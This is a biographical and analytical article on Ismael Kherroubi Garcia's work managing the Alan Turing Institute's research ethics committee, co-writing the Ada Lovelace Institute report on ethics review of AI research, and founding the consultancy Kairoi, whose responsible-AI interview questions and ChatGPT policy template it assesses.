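# Ismael Kherroubi Garcia: from research ethics at the Alan Turing Institute to founding Kairoi

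## Education, early career and the research ethics post at the Alan Turing Institute

Ismael Kherroubi Garcia is a consultant in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) and in research governance, the policies, roles and procedures an institution uses to oversee its research. He worked in finance and then in human resources before moving into ethics. From 2020 to early 2022 he managed the research ethics committee of the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI. He founded a consultancy, Kairoi, in August 2022.

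His time at the Turing Institute is of interest because ethics committees grew up around medical experiments, and AI researchers now send them proposals that may involve no patients or volunteers. Kerasidou and colleagues note that review bodies increasingly have to assess AI research and that this is difficult. They cite, among other works, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a report on ethics committees that Kherroubi Garcia co-wrote. What is known of his work at the Turing comes mostly from him, in two CVs on his website and an interview. The institute's documents cover only a few parts of it.

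### The institute and research ethics committees

Five universities and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funding body, created the Alan Turing Institute in 2015. It initially focused on data science and added AI in 2017 on the government's recommendation. It is a charity, so its trustees are accountable for the risks it takes, including the ethical risks of its research.

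A research ethics committee (REC), which Americans call an institutional review board, reviews research proposals before the work starts. It can approve a proposal, ask for changes, or require them before the project can go ahead. Committees have had this power since the 1960s, and many journals and conferences will not accept work that fails such a review.

The principles they apply came out of medicine. The judges who tried Nazi doctors at Nuremberg included ten rules for permissible experiments on people in their 1947 verdict. The World Medical Association adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964, partly so that doctors could regulate themselves before governments did it for them. In the United States, the Belmont Report of 1979 responded to several scandals, among them the Tuskegee study. Over 40 years, researchers in that study observed 399 Black men with syphilis and 201 without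 it, deceived them about the experiment, and did not give the infected men the cure that became available in the 1940s.

All these codes assume a researcher on one side and an identifiable human subject on the other, which has limited what committees review. The Ada Lovelace Institute distinguishes harm to participants during the research from failures of research integrity, such as invented data, and from the effects of the results on society. Traditionally, a REC considers only harm to participants, and only once, at the start. Peer reviewers are supposed to catch bad science, and responsibility for the wider effects rests largely with the researchers. An AI project that uses a public dataset may have no participants in the committee's sense, so many guidelines don't require a review. Even projects that are reviewed can pass on narrow grounds, as when image-recognition research that claimed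 to identify homosexuality passed an institutional ethics review.

### Alicante and the London School of Economics

Kherroubi Garcia studied business management and administration at the University of Alicante, in Spain, from 2011 to 2015. His dissertation was about professors' leadership styles and their influence on students. He developed a theoretical framework and a questionnaire but, according to his longer CV, lacked the resources to collect answers.

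In September 2019 he began a master's in Philosophy of the Social Sciences at the London School of Economics (LSE). He finished it in August 2022 with an overall distinction, and with distinctions in Organisational Ethics, in Philosophy of Race and Gender, and for his dissertation, "On the Ontology of Multidisciplinary Epistemic Groups".

Ontology, in the title, is the part of philosophy that asks what kinds of things there are. An epistemic group is a group that is trying to find something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology* includes the pursuit of truth by groups, or collective agents, among its field's concerns, whereas philosophers in the tradition of Descartes wrote almost exclusively about individuals. "Multidisciplinary" has a narrower sense than in everyday speech. In the glossary of the National Academies' *The Science and Practice of Team Science*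 (2025), it describes work to which each discipline contributes separately, while interdisciplinary work blends or juxtaposes the disciplines' concepts and methods.

The question in the title is whether a research team, such as a statistician, a doctor and a lawyer working on one study, is only a set of people who each contribute a piece, or something in its own right that can know things no member knows alone. Kherroubi Garcia describes the subject more practically, as "the nature of building research teams from diverse disciplines", and on his CVs he gives the topic but not the argument.

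### Through human resources to the Turing

His first job after Alicante was at Bloomberg, the financial data company. From January 2016 he helped customers with currency, bond and portfolio analysis in English and Spanish. By 2017 he was an acting deputy team leader and was working with the human resources (HR) department on the summer internship. He moved into HR in February 2018 as an administrator at Art Fund, an arts charity, where he handled requests from job applicants and former staff to see the personal data the charity held on them. He also took a diploma in people management that year.

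From September 2018 he spent a year as an HR generalist at the Royal Opera House in London. Much of the work was high-volume recruitment, but he also interviewed the three HR managers to develop a more standard hiring process for the whole house, and ran twice-yearly sessions with senior executives on the organisation's culture. The Turing Institute hired him as a recruitment officer in October 2019, a month after his master's began. He wrote job descriptions, interviewed candidates for posts up to associate data scientist, and standardised the internal process.

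Between January and July 2020, he and two fellow students researched why so few disabled students attended LSE. They analysed eight years of admissions data and surveyed 150 disabled students. By his account, the school's disability service adopted their recommendations.

### Running the Ethics Advisory Group

In April 2020 Kherroubi Garcia moved from recruitment to research ethics within the institute. His two CVs give the job different titles and end dates. On the longer one he is "Research Ethics Governance Manager" until January 2022, in a stand-alone position reporting to the committee's chair. On the shorter one he is "Ethics Research Assistant" until December 2021, and he lists the post under research rather than professional experience. The titles suggest different levels of seniority. The duties that appear on both CVs, which include designing a committee process and training senior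 researchers, sound more like a manager's.

The committee was called the Ethics Advisory Group. It had existed since at least spring 2019, when Niccolo Tempini of the University of Exeter, another co-author of *Looking before we leap*, began serving on it. Kherroubi Garcia managed its members and procedure, and did the first review of every application. He also worked with the General Counsel, the institute's chief lawyer, and the legal team to draw up policies connecting ethics review with the rest of the institute's governance. Ethics researchers in the Public Policy Programme and a co-chair of the equality, diversity and inclusion group advised on these policies. In *Building a responsible culture of AI Innovation*, he told Andy Gordon that he had "managed and overhauled" the committee.

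He says the overhaul gave the committee a new process and researchers a new questionnaire. He names two sources for the questionnaire. One is the Alan Turing Institute's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide that David Leslie, then Ethics Fellow in the Public Policy Programme, wrote with help from the UK government's Office for Artificial Intelligence and Government Digital Service. The other is *The Turing Way*, an openly written online handbook on reproducible, ethical and collaborative data science, to which he contributed an introduction to research ethics in 2020. He does not say which questions came from which source.

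### An application, question by question

*Research Ethics Committees Processes*, a chapter of *The Turing Way*, covers what such a form should ask. It names no individual author and is about RECs in general, so it cannot stand in for the Turing's own questionnaire. But its editors marked it for the institute's Data Study Groups, short events where researchers work together on real data problems, and Kherroubi Garcia taught research ethics through the same programme. The chapter also recommends that applicants read Leslie's guide. It is therefore a fair indication of the kind of form the Turing's applicants had to fill in.

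Take an imaginary team that wants to train software to detect abusive posts on social media. The chapter has five headline questions for them.

1. **Project description.** The team states its objectives, the scientific question and why the answer matters, and explains how the project fits the institution's aims. Text from a successful grant proposal will often do, if the team brings it up to date.
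2. **Data and methodology.** The team explains which posts it will use and why it needs them, and why this method is the right one. A data management plan helps.
3. **Consent.** If the posts already exist online, the team checks the terms on which the platform makes them available, and whether the planned use matches the purpose for which someone collected them. If it recruits volunteers, say to label posts as abusive, it has to give them an information sheet and a consent form.
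4. **Privacy and security.** The team describes how it will store the data, who can get at them, and how it will make them anonymous if it intends to.
5. **Further societal consequences.** The team sets out the risks to society, to the environment and to people, including the researchers, who in this case will spend months reading abuse. It must also explain what it will do about each risk.

The last question on the form goes beyond the traditional scope of a REC. A team using only public posts might have little to write under consent, but would still have to consider what happens if a government uses its software to silence critics. The chapter also advises against citing a project's benefits to offset its risks, which safeguards have to address.

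By Kherroubi Garcia's account, completed applications at the Turing went first to him, and he read them and convened research teams to discuss their work. He does not record on either CV how the Ethics Advisory Group reached its decisions, how many applications it saw, or whether it ever turned one down. Without this information, it is hard to tell how much difference the new process made.

### Training and projects

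Through the Data Study Groups, he taught both principal investigators, who lead research projects, and people early in their careers. He also helped the Public Policy Programme prepare training materials for civil servants on Leslie's guide. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón et al., 2024), a Turing workbook with notes for people running training sessions, provides some confirmation of this by listing him as the last of thirteen authors. The workbook came out two years after he left, and the list does not show which parts he wrote.

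As part of this work, he and Adrian Weller, a machine-learning researcher, analysed a draft toolkit on AI and data protection risks for a consultation by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator. He also took part in workshops on the ethics of digital twins, computer models of physical things such as buildings or railways.

He says he worked with the principal investigators of projects including an observatory for online harms, a project on trustworthy identity systems, and the COVID-19 app of NHSX, the National Health Service's digital innovation unit. The app, the best known of these, did contact tracing and was made public in April 2020, the month he took up the ethics post. *Bringing ethics into governance* (Samuel and Lucivero, 2021) recounts that the app had its own ethics advisory board. In a draft report on the board's work, NHSX (2020) calls it the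 "Ethics Advisory Group", which is also the name of the Turing's committee, but the two were separate bodies. Kherroubi Garcia does not claim to have sat on the NHSX board, and his part was presumably confined to the Turing's side of the project.

### The institute's later ethics policy

The Alan Turing Institute now reviews research under its *Turing Research Ethics (TREx) Policy*, which its board approved on 29 November 2021 and its company secretary last reviewed in December 2024. By default, any original research by the institute's staff needs review, whether or not it involves human participants, and so does research that makes more than trivial use of the institute's computing or staff time. Research associated with the institute also needs review if a reasonable person would be likely to raise ethical concerns about it.

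Under this policy, the team studying online abuse would fill in two forms. In the first, the team assesses whether it has dealt with related matters such as data protection and export controls. The second is the ethics application, which a secretariat in the corporate governance team reads and places in one of four categories.

| Category | Initial assessment | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A | The form does not meet the basic criteria | The secretariat explains why, and the team may resubmit |
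| B | Few or no concerns are likely | At least one reviewer gives an opinion, which the panel then checks |
| C | Concerns are likely | At least one reviewer reads the form, and the panel gives an opinion |
| D | Concerns are significant, or no safeguard is adequate | After the reviewer and the panel, the chief executive decides |

The panel has three to nine members, none of whom may also be a reviewer. Researchers must meet any conditions it attaches to its approval, but they don't have to follow its recommendations. If the members are deadlocked, the chief executive decides, and can pass the hardest cases on to the board's Audit and Risk Committee. In Kherroubi Garcia's time, one person in a stand-alone post did the first reading of every application. Under the TREx policy, the secretariat and a group of reviewers divide the reading between them.

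It is uncertain how much of this originated with him. Both CVs show that he was still in post when the board approved the policy. He says he designed a new committee process with the General Counsel, whose office owns the policy. But the policy does not name him, his CVs do not mention TREx, and the institute has reviewed the text at least twice since he left. He may well have contributed to the first version, but the sources do not establish that he did.

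The policy also differs from a plan that he and his co-authors described in *Looking before we leap*. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Turing was working in 2022 towards continuous ethics review, modelled on the way software teams build, test and correct in short loops. Researchers would talk to the REC while they were still defining a project, and the REC would review it again when they gained access to data, during the analysis, and before publication. The reasoning was that some problems cannot be foreseen. For instance, a team that produces synthetic data cannot know at the outset what ethical questions publishing the data will raise. Such a system would need a pool of practising researchers as reviewers, permanent specialist staff, and someone with the authority to reject a project that already had funding.

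The TREx policy provides for the pool of reviewers and lets the chief executive withhold approval. It still centres on one application, preferably made before the research begins. The secretariat may later check whether a team has met its conditions, and the panel can then change its opinion, but the policy does not require further rounds of review during analysis or before publication.

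## Writing on ethics review for AI research, with Kirstie Whitaker and others

Kherroubi Garcia began writing about research ethics in 2020, the year he took over managing the Turing's ethics committee. He wrote most of this work with others. It started with a guide for researchers and led to *Looking before we leap*, the report on how research ethics committees handle AI.

### The Guide to Ethical Research

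In late 2020 he, Laura Carter and Sophia Batchelor joined Open Life Science, a mentoring programme for open science projects. They wanted to start a Guide to Ethical Research as a new part of *The Turing Way*. They explain in *Project Report* that they felt contributing to science and to society should not be separate activities, and that they wanted to help data scientists think about ethics throughout a project.

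They aimed for a first draft, ten contributors and two live-streamed writing sessions. Eight people worked on chapters that November at a Book Dash, a group writing event, and 17 joined the project's online channel. By the end of the programme, the team had several well-developed chapters and some outlines, but no full draft. The live streams failed because of technical problems. Much of the early work was preparation. The three checked that they were not duplicating other parts of the handbook and asked possible contributors what was holding them back. Batchelor also taught the other two to use GitHub, the website contributors use to edit the handbook.

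He also helped with workshops on Data Hazard labels, which imitate the warning labels on dangerous chemicals. Researchers attach them to a data science project to flag risks such as reinforcing existing biases, invading people's privacy or using a lot of energy. The labels give people from different fields a shared vocabulary for what might go wrong with a project but, unlike a REC, they cannot stop it.

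### Who wrote *Looking before we leap*, and how

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute that studies how data and AI affect society, published the report *Looking before we leap* on 13 December 2022. Kherroubi Garcia co-authored it with Mylene Petermann and Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, Niccolò Tempini of Exeter, and Kirstie Whitaker of the Turing. Whitaker, a neuroscientist by training, started the handbook *The Turing Way* and led it at the Turing. Kherroubi Garcia was also involved in it. The report does not list each author's contributions, and it is not known what either of them wrote.

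A £100,000 grant from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funding body, paid for the work. The team reviewed the literature, interviewed eight experts, and in May 2021 held workshops with 42 people from universities, companies and other research institutions. Batchelor was one of the participants. Kherroubi Garcia was still managing the Turing's committee then, though the report lists him under Kairoi, his later consultancy.

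The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges two limits to this evidence. Little independent research exists on ethics committees in companies, so the evidence came largely from companies and their staff. The research also covered only the UK, Europe and the United States. A further limit is that many of the participants sat on ethics committees or studied AI ethics for a living. They knew the problems at first hand, but were unlikely to conclude that ethics committees should have less money or less to do.

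### Six problems

The authors identify six difficulties that RECs have with AI and data science.

1. Committees lack time, money and training. Members are usually unpaid, and few committees understand both the technical methods and the field in which a team wants to apply them.
2. The principles that committees inherited from medicine fit AI research poorly. One public dataset contains 70,000 images of faces from a photo-sharing website, and researchers who reuse data of this kind often have no practical way to ask the people in it for consent.
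3. There are plenty of ethical principles for AI, but most concern building and using AI systems rather than doing research on them. Many committees fall back on data protection law, which covers only part of the subject.
4. Projects with several partners may have to go through several committees, which can disagree. A 2011 survey of studies of American review boards found that some boards had approved projects without restrictions while others restricted or rejected similar ones. The Health Research Authority coordinates clinical RECs in the UK, but AI research has no equivalent.
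5. Committees miss harms that appear late and harms to society. One team worked on recognising members of China's Uighur minority from their faces. The pictures came from the internet, so the work did not count as research on human subjects and passed ethics review.
6. Companies disclose little about how their committees work. These committees often have more staff and a wider remit than those at universities, but none of the ones represented at the workshops had outside members. Google introduced a special review for "sensitive topics" in 2020, and in at least three reported cases researchers had to make their papers sound more positive.

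Some of these complaints, such as that RECs are slow and inconsistent, were made by researchers in many fields long before the current interest in AI. The fifth problem matters most to the argument because more staff and better training would not solve it. A well-funded committee that reviewed the Uighur project only once, and considered only its participants, would still have approved it.

### Eight recommendations

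| Addressed to | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| RECs in universities and companies | 1. Ask researchers for a statement of their work's wider effects on society. 2. Review high-risk projects at several stages. 3. Recruit members from more disciplines, and people whom the research may affect. |
| Research institutions | 4. Set up hubs for training and for sharing past cases. 5. In companies, publish the criteria for review and consult outside experts. |
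| Funders, conferences, journals and policymakers | 6. Agree on standard principles for AI research, a "Belmont 2.0". 7. Reward researchers who think about ethics. 8. Pay for ethics review. |

The second recommendation would change a committee's work the most. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's sketch of it, a team assesses its own project at the design stage and goes through a normal review at the development stage. High-risk projects return before publication, when the committee can ask whether the findings have created new dangers and whether the data or code is safe to release. Two or three years later, the committee may look at who has used the work and whether the harms it feared have occurred.

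Participants disagreed sharply over how much power the first recommendation should give a committee. Some thought a REC should be able to reject a project because of its likely effects on society. Others did not want research institutions deciding which research is socially acceptable, and feared that committees would police harms that had not happened. They preferred to make researchers write the statement without having the committee judge its content. The paper leaves the question open, though the answer affects the whole proposal. Under the second approach, a committee would have made the Uighur team describe the risk of surveillance but could not have stopped the work because of it.

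### A case for the committee

The authors also wrote six mock applications for training committee members and researchers. They invented the projects to avoid singling out any real team, and took the application form's five headings from *The Turing Way*. The Ada Lovelace Institute asks readers to imagine that they sit on a REC and to consider what harm the project could do to participants and society, what would reduce it, and what else they need to find out and from whom.

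In the fourth application, a team wants to train software to predict from a photograph of a tattoo which London gang, if any, its owner belongs to. The police would use the predictions in investigations, and prisons would use them to keep rival gang members apart. The team would train the software on part of a police and prison database of more than 1.3 million photographs, which officers took during arrests, surveillance and interviews with new prisoners. Each photograph has a code for the person instead of a name, and a gang affiliation entered by an officer. The team has left out tattoos on faces.

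A committee concerned only with participants might find little to discuss, because the team is not recruiting anyone and the police already hold the photographs lawfully. A member who follows the three prompts would probably begin with the gang affiliations, which are officers' judgements that the team admits it cannot check. The software would therefore learn to predict what an officer would have entered, not whether someone is in a gang. If officers have been too ready to suspect people from a particular community, the software may learn to treat tattoos popular there as signs of gang membership. Testing it on other photographs from the same database would not expose the error, because the same officers supplied the answers counted as correct.

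The team promises to attach a warning that the predictions are not fully accurate, and to run live trials to measure how often they are correct. The committee should ask how the team will establish who belongs to a gang during those trials. If the team has to ask another officer, the trials will repeat the original problem. Mistakes during the trials could also hurt people. A prisoner the software wrongly clears might share a wing with rival gang members, and a suspect it wrongly links to a gang might receive a harsher sentence.

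The team describes the photographs as non-personal data. But the code links all the pictures of one person's tattoos, which may be distinctive enough to identify them, and the police have other records for comparison. Nothing indicates that the people photographed agreed to this use. Some were under arrest at the time and others were under surveillance.

According to the application, the owners of the database also plan to add the charges against each suspect later, and the team suggests that future research might predict a person's role in a gang, such as hitman. Approval at the start would not properly cover these plans, because nobody yet knows how the first version will perform. A committee using the multi-stage model could require the team to return before the live trials and again before using the new data. It could also ask to hear from prison staff and from people the police had wrongly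 recorded as gang members.

The team concludes that its software will do more good than harm. The form encourages this conclusion by asking what benefits might "balance or outweigh" any negative effects. The application is not ready for approval under the stricter rule in *The Turing Way*, which says that benefits do not offset risks. The project's main protections against a wrong prediction are the warning and a human decision-maker, who may have no better information than the software. The case studies have no model answers, and a committee could reasonably reject this project outright.

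### Why keep the committees?

The case for building on RECs starts with how quickly AI research reaches the public. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, companies were selling products that turn text into images less than a year after the first research on the technique. Flawed datasets and models are difficult to correct once they are in use, and peer reviewers normally see the work only after it is finished. Projects therefore need earlier review by a body with the power to delay them, which RECs already provide. Kherroubi Garcia and his co-authors want to widen what RECs examine and give them the staff and money to do it.

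In his own May 2023 summary of the report for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), a non-profit where he later took on other roles, Kherroubi Garcia puts the argument more bluntly: "There is no need to reinvent the wheel". RECs have existed for decades, he argues, and can help people move from debating values to putting them into practice. His example is a mental health non-profit that let its supporters use ChatGPT to write replies to people seeking help. The founder maintained that the experiment was exempt from informed consent. Kherroubi Garcia thinks RECs are best equipped to handle such questions, and in this case he is surely right. But the case concerns consent from identifiable people, which RECs have always dealt with. It is a good reason to keep them, though it does not show that they can also judge effects on society.

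Critics have long said that ethics review is slow, and Kherroubi Garcia and his co-authors report that some researchers have abandoned projects because of the delays. Multi-stage review could make this worse. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that it might take several times as many hours from committee members and staff, and cites other researchers' warning that overlapping committees could confuse applicants and duplicate work. Kherroubi Garcia and his co-authors propose keeping the extra stages for high-risk projects and letting researchers consult the committee informally between stages. This would spare most teams the extra stages if committees can identify high-risk projects early, which the authors concede is difficult because a committee may fail to imagine some of the risks.

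Lack of resources is the more serious objection, because nearly every other recommendation depends on the eighth, which concerns resources. The authors want the UK government to set money aside for ethics review and institutions to pay members and outside experts, but they do not estimate the cost. If a university adopted the new duties without new funding, the same unpaid volunteers would have more to read, and their reviews would probably become quicker and shallower.

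Researchers may also treat a statement about their work's effects on society as just another form to fill in. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required such a statement with every paper in 2020. Some researchers objected that it would become a box-ticking exercise, and in 2021 the conference replaced the separate statement with items on a checklist. Stanford University was trying a different method around the same time, and its results are the best evidence the authors had on whether these statements change anything.

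### Evidence from Stanford

In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who apply to one of the university's AI funding programmes must submit a statement of their project's risks to society and how its design will reduce them. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal the programme wants to fund. They send comments and can ask the team to revise its plans. The programme releases the money only after the review is complete.

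The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for a further response on all six large proposals and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported every project. One of the large grants was for AI tutoring software. The panel pointed out that if the software learned to keep as many students as possible, it might concentrate on those likely to stay anyway and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The team agreed to work with experts on educational equity and to test the software with diverse groups.

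Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 small projects, and researchers from 23 of them replied. Of those who replied, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. The Ada Lovelace Institute quotes this figure as the result of a study of 41 submissions, but the survey covered only the small projects. The study did not measure what the researchers thought or did beforehand, and a few said they had chosen the programme because it included an ethics review. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a specific change they had made, including one who had reorganised the whole project around privacy. Six others expected the review to affect their work later, and five did not think it had changed their design.

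The panel's comments are stronger evidence because they do not depend on researchers' impressions of themselves. Panel members raised risks that the team had not mentioned in 26 of the 35 small projects, which would not have happened if researchers had only filed a statement. Some researchers treated the statement as a formality at first, listing risks only to argue that they were unlikely, so Stanford required them to say what they would do about each one. The panel still sometimes accepted weak commitments. A team developing sensors to detect stress at work, which an employer could use to spy on staff, got its grant after promising to explain the privacy features in its papers.

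All the researchers surveyed were willing to go through the process again, but 37% of those whose projects had passed without a further response would do so only if they had to. This suggests that a voluntary scheme would miss many of them.

Stanford's experience supports the first recommendation, but offers less support for giving the job to existing committees. The university set up a separate panel alongside its institutional review board. Under US federal rules, these boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that research produces, so an American university can't simply add the question to the board's form. Bernstein and colleagues also saw an advantage in working outside those rules, because the panel could change its methods as it learned. Quinn Waeiss of Stanford later discussed the question with Kherroubi Garcia, Petermann, Strait and Dawn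 Bloxwich of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, at an Ada Lovelace Institute event about the report.

### Evidence from Oxford

The University of Oxford has since examined whether its own committees can review AI research adequately. Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues (2025) write in *Ethics Review of AI research* that the university's central research ethics committee began the review in 2023. It studied existing guidance and then, in March 2024, helped hold a half-day workshop for committee members and researchers who work on or with AI. Participants generally agreed that the existing system was a good basis and that AI did not need a new one.

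They also wanted changes, several of which resemble those proposed in *Looking before we leap*. They suggested training for committee members, a panel of specialists to advise them, and a trial of "rolling review" for projects likely to change a lot as they proceed. Some participants worried about delays, asked for faster decisions, and warned committees against treating a project as high-risk merely because it used AI. By the time the article appeared, the central committee was setting up the specialist panel and a register of AI studies. It was still monitoring applications to see whether rolling review would be useful.

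The documents the committee read included *Looking before we leap*, Leslie's guide, the Turing's ethics policy and a later Ada Lovelace Institute report about Stanford's review. Kerasidou and colleagues also cite work from 2018 and 2021 in support of similar ideas, so Oxford may well have reached the same conclusions without *Looking before we leap*. Oxford's review is useful evidence because people in another institution, with their own applications to deal with, also chose to adapt what they had. But it is the opinion of one workshop, and Oxford has not yet published results that show whether the changes lead to better decisions.

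Oxford made the least progress on the part of the plan that departs furthest from traditional ethics review. Participants discussed the energy AI research uses and its effects on society, but did not agree on how to weigh them. For instance, they could not say how a committee should compare the energy needs of a cancer study with those of an art project, or whether a committee should decide this at all. Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that ethics committees at funding bodies might be better placed to handle some of these questions, and Stanford had already tied its review to funding.

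## Kairoi and its tools for a responsible AI culture

After leaving the Turing Institute, Kherroubi Garcia worked in areas such as training, job interviews and workplace rules. These reach people earlier than an ethics committee, which can only review the projects that researchers bring to it. He started with a course for NASA and founded his consultancy, Kairoi, in August 2022.

### The NASA course

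The course was part of Transform to Open Science, which NASA describes as a $40 million, five-year mission to speed up the adoption of open science, the practice of sharing the data, software and results of research. NASA wanted 20,000 researchers to earn an open science badge. In June 2022, Kherroubi Garcia joined the small team writing the first of the curriculum's five modules, "Ethos of Open Science", as a subject matter expert. In slides for a workshop that November, Gentemann and Ivey (2022), who led the programme's work on science and on equity, list the module's questions as what open science is and how it benefits individual researchers and science as a whole.

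By his account, the team produced its material in a one-week hackathon, then revised it with NASA staff. He researched the history of open science and summarised existing initiatives, including the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. He told Gordon that the project let him explore how to convey "the cultural change needed for responsible research practices".

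The longer of his two CVs lists October 2022 as the end of this work, and the shorter lists June 2023. October 2022 is more likely. The shorter CV links to his master's dissertation as a work in progress and does not mention Kairoi, so he probably wrote it in the summer of 2022 and gave the date he expected to finish.

### The firm and its clients

Kairoi is the plural of *kairos*, an Ancient Greek word for an opportune time. Kherroubi Garcia told Gordon that the name is about making use of moments when decisions are critical. The firm advises organisations on technical standards, public engagement, governance and how they communicate about AI. On its GitHub page, Kairoi describes this work as centring "human processes in AI development".

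Kairoi is a small business. On his longer CV, Kherroubi Garcia says he runs it part-time, and he lists payroll, accounting and brand design among his duties.

By July 2023 he had worked through Kairoi with We and AI, a British non-profit that promotes public understanding of AI, with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and with the NHS Health Research Authority. He names them in the interview but doesn't describe the work. The Health Research Authority is the client closest to his work at the Turing because it plays a part in clinical ethics review. In his CV, he mentions writing content for Scotland's online course on AI and launching a report on AI governance, but doesn't name the clients.

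### Innovators, buyers and end users

Kherroubi Garcia described a responsible AI culture in the same interview, which Gordon published in July 2023 for an audience of non-profits. Staff in such a culture have a say, understand what AI tools are and what they can do effectively, and treat AI as powerful but significantly limited. He argues that an organisation needs many kinds of people to form a realistic view of AI, because nobody in a single department sees all of its effects.

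Kherroubi Garcia divides the people and organisations involved into three groups. Innovators develop the technology, and he includes many universities among them. Buyers acquire it, as most charities do when they pay for IT systems with some AI in them. End users are individuals who use AI to find a route, get medical care or look for a job. The groups overlap. He counts all staff as end users, and an engineer who builds one system is an end user of others.

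Kherroubi Garcia therefore advises organisations to begin with an internal stakeholder map, which lists the people AI affects and what each could contribute. He says generative AI has made this more useful because people in marketing or finance now learn first-hand what the tools do well and badly. Legal staff know about data protection law and the European Union's AI Act, which developers might otherwise overlook.

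"End user" is the weakest of the three categories. If an employer's software rejects a job applicant's CV, the applicant has not used the software in any ordinary sense. Kherroubi Garcia includes people "seeking employment" when he explains the term to Gordon, but he narrows it to employees in Kairoi's interview questions. That leaves people outside the organisation who are affected by its AI without a category of their own.

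### A charity's chatbot

Gordon asked him what a responsible approach to AI in fundraising would look like. Kherroubi Garcia imagined a charity that has decided to put a chatbot on a fundraising campaign's website. The chatbot would answer basic questions about the campaign, help visitors find their way around the site and let them sign up for emails.

He would involve fundraisers and user-experience designers while the charity is developing the chatbot, because the charity wants it to generate leads and keep people interested in the campaign, and engineers may not know how to do either. The fundraisers would check that the chatbot's tone is appropriate and that it steers conversations towards relevant subjects. The designers would advise on the interface and on how the chatbot fits into the rest of the site.

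His advice about internal mapping would include lawyers, though he does not mention them in this example. The chatbot collects email addresses, so the charity has to comply with data protection law.

Kherroubi Garcia thinks members of the public should take part throughout. The charity would ask them whether they see any value in the idea, how they might use it and what problems they expect. He argues that people are more likely to trust a tool they helped make, and that their experience will improve it. The charity would have to prepare an accurate introduction to AI and the chatbot for people who know little about either, and he warns against turning this into a sales pitch. It would also have to consult people from different backgrounds, and he suggests looking first at the diversity of its own staff.

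The timing of the consultation matters more than he acknowledges. If the charity asks supporters only after it has chosen a chatbot, they can improve the wording but are unlikely to persuade it that a phone line would be better. Nobody he would consult can hold up the project as a REC can, so the charity can listen to everyone and still go ahead.

### The Responsible AI Interview Questions

In May 2023 Kherroubi Garcia published Kairoi's *Responsible AI Interview Questions*, a set of questions for employers to ask job candidates. The questions draw on his background in recruitment and ethics, and anyone may copy and adapt them.

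Each of the three groups gets four questions, each with a criterion for the interviewer to assess. In the first, which is nearly the same for everyone, the candidate names a recent AI "scandal" and explains why it matters to them or to the department. The other three depend on the role.

| Group | Typical jobs | What the other three questions ask |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | Engineers, data scientists, product managers | Whether AI systems have consequences nobody can foresee; when the candidate suggested a way to reduce unjust bias or address public concerns; what else people could use the employer's system for |
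| Buyers | Staff in HR, finance, operations and IT | When the candidate spotted a risk in workplace technology, whom they told and what happened; what they look for before buying an AI system; how they would make sure colleagues use it safely |
| End users | All employees | What worries people about AI at work; what modern technology could do for this job; which of the employer's own initiatives on safe use the candidate can name |

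The questions about past conduct are the most useful, because a candidate who has never raised a concern will find it hard to invent a convincing example and its outcome. The scandal question is easier to prepare for. The question for innovators about other uses could reveal whether an engineer thinks about misuse, but its criterion covers only potential benefits. An interviewer who followed it closely would give no credit to a candidate who pointed out that the police could use a photo-sorting tool against protesters.

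Kairoi also wrote a case study of the questions for the UK government's website, under the same title, *Responsible AI Interview Questions*. In it, the firm connects the questions to three of the five principles in the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation.

- **Safety, security and robustness.** Candidates who do well will be more careful with AI tools, and so with the data of the company, its suppliers and its customers.
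- **Fairness.** New staff from every department will feel able to speak up about AI, which brings more perspectives into decisions.
- **Accountability and governance.** Employers can put the questions to senior executives and non-executive directors too, so that people who understand AI set the organisation's strategy.

Kairoi does not connect the questions to the other two principles (transparency and explainability; contestability and redress). Of the three connections it does make, the one to fairness is the weakest, because a company could consult every department about a recruitment tool and still buy one that discriminates if nobody tests it.

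The only limitation Kairoi states is that the questions are intentionally vague, so that they suit many settings. Employers have to adapt them, which may take specialist knowledge. Kairoi says it wrote the questions because organisations that are only beginning to think about AI struggle to write their own, but these organisations are the least likely to have a specialist. The criteria don't help much, because they name the quality to look for without describing a good or a poor answer. Kairoi offers to write more tailored questions for employers who get in touch, so the free version also advertises the firm.

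The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) publishes the case study in its *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a collection of examples submitted by organisations. DSIT states that including a case study does not mean it endorses the technique or the organisation behind it. It defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system meets criteria such as regulations or ethical guidelines. Most of the techniques it describes, such as bias audits and performance tests, examine a system, whereas Kairoi's questions are about the people who will work with one.

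### The ChatGPT policy

The last question for end users assumes that the employer has a public policy on AI, and Kairoi offers a free template for one. Kherroubi Garcia told Gordon that the Template ChatGPT Use Policy gives staff guidelines for getting the most out of the tool while using it safely. By July 2023 the template had versions for Spain, France and Belgium, though he does not say who adapted them or which organisations use them.

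He later gave more of the reasoning in *Moving Beyond the Hype*, an article written with Jodie Pimentel of the International WELL Building Institute (IWBI), which sets standards for healthy buildings. Staff who use public AI tools may disclose confidential company data, and the article describes two ways companies have responded. Some banned AI, which may leave them behind their competitors. Others built their own tools, which most small organisations cannot afford. A written policy is cheaper than either, but it depends on staff following it when nobody is checking what they type.

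### The framework for healthy buildings

IWBI is also the client for which Kairoi's work is easiest to trace. It publishes the WELL Building Standard, which covers air, light and noise, among other things. IWBI began by studying AI for its own purposes, then decided to produce guidance for architects, builders, property companies and others in its field. It brought in Kairoi to do desk research and run workshops with a group of staff it called AI champions. IWBI published the result, *AI Framework for Advancing Healthy Built Environments*, in 2024. It presumably paid Kairoi as a consultant, though neither has published the terms.

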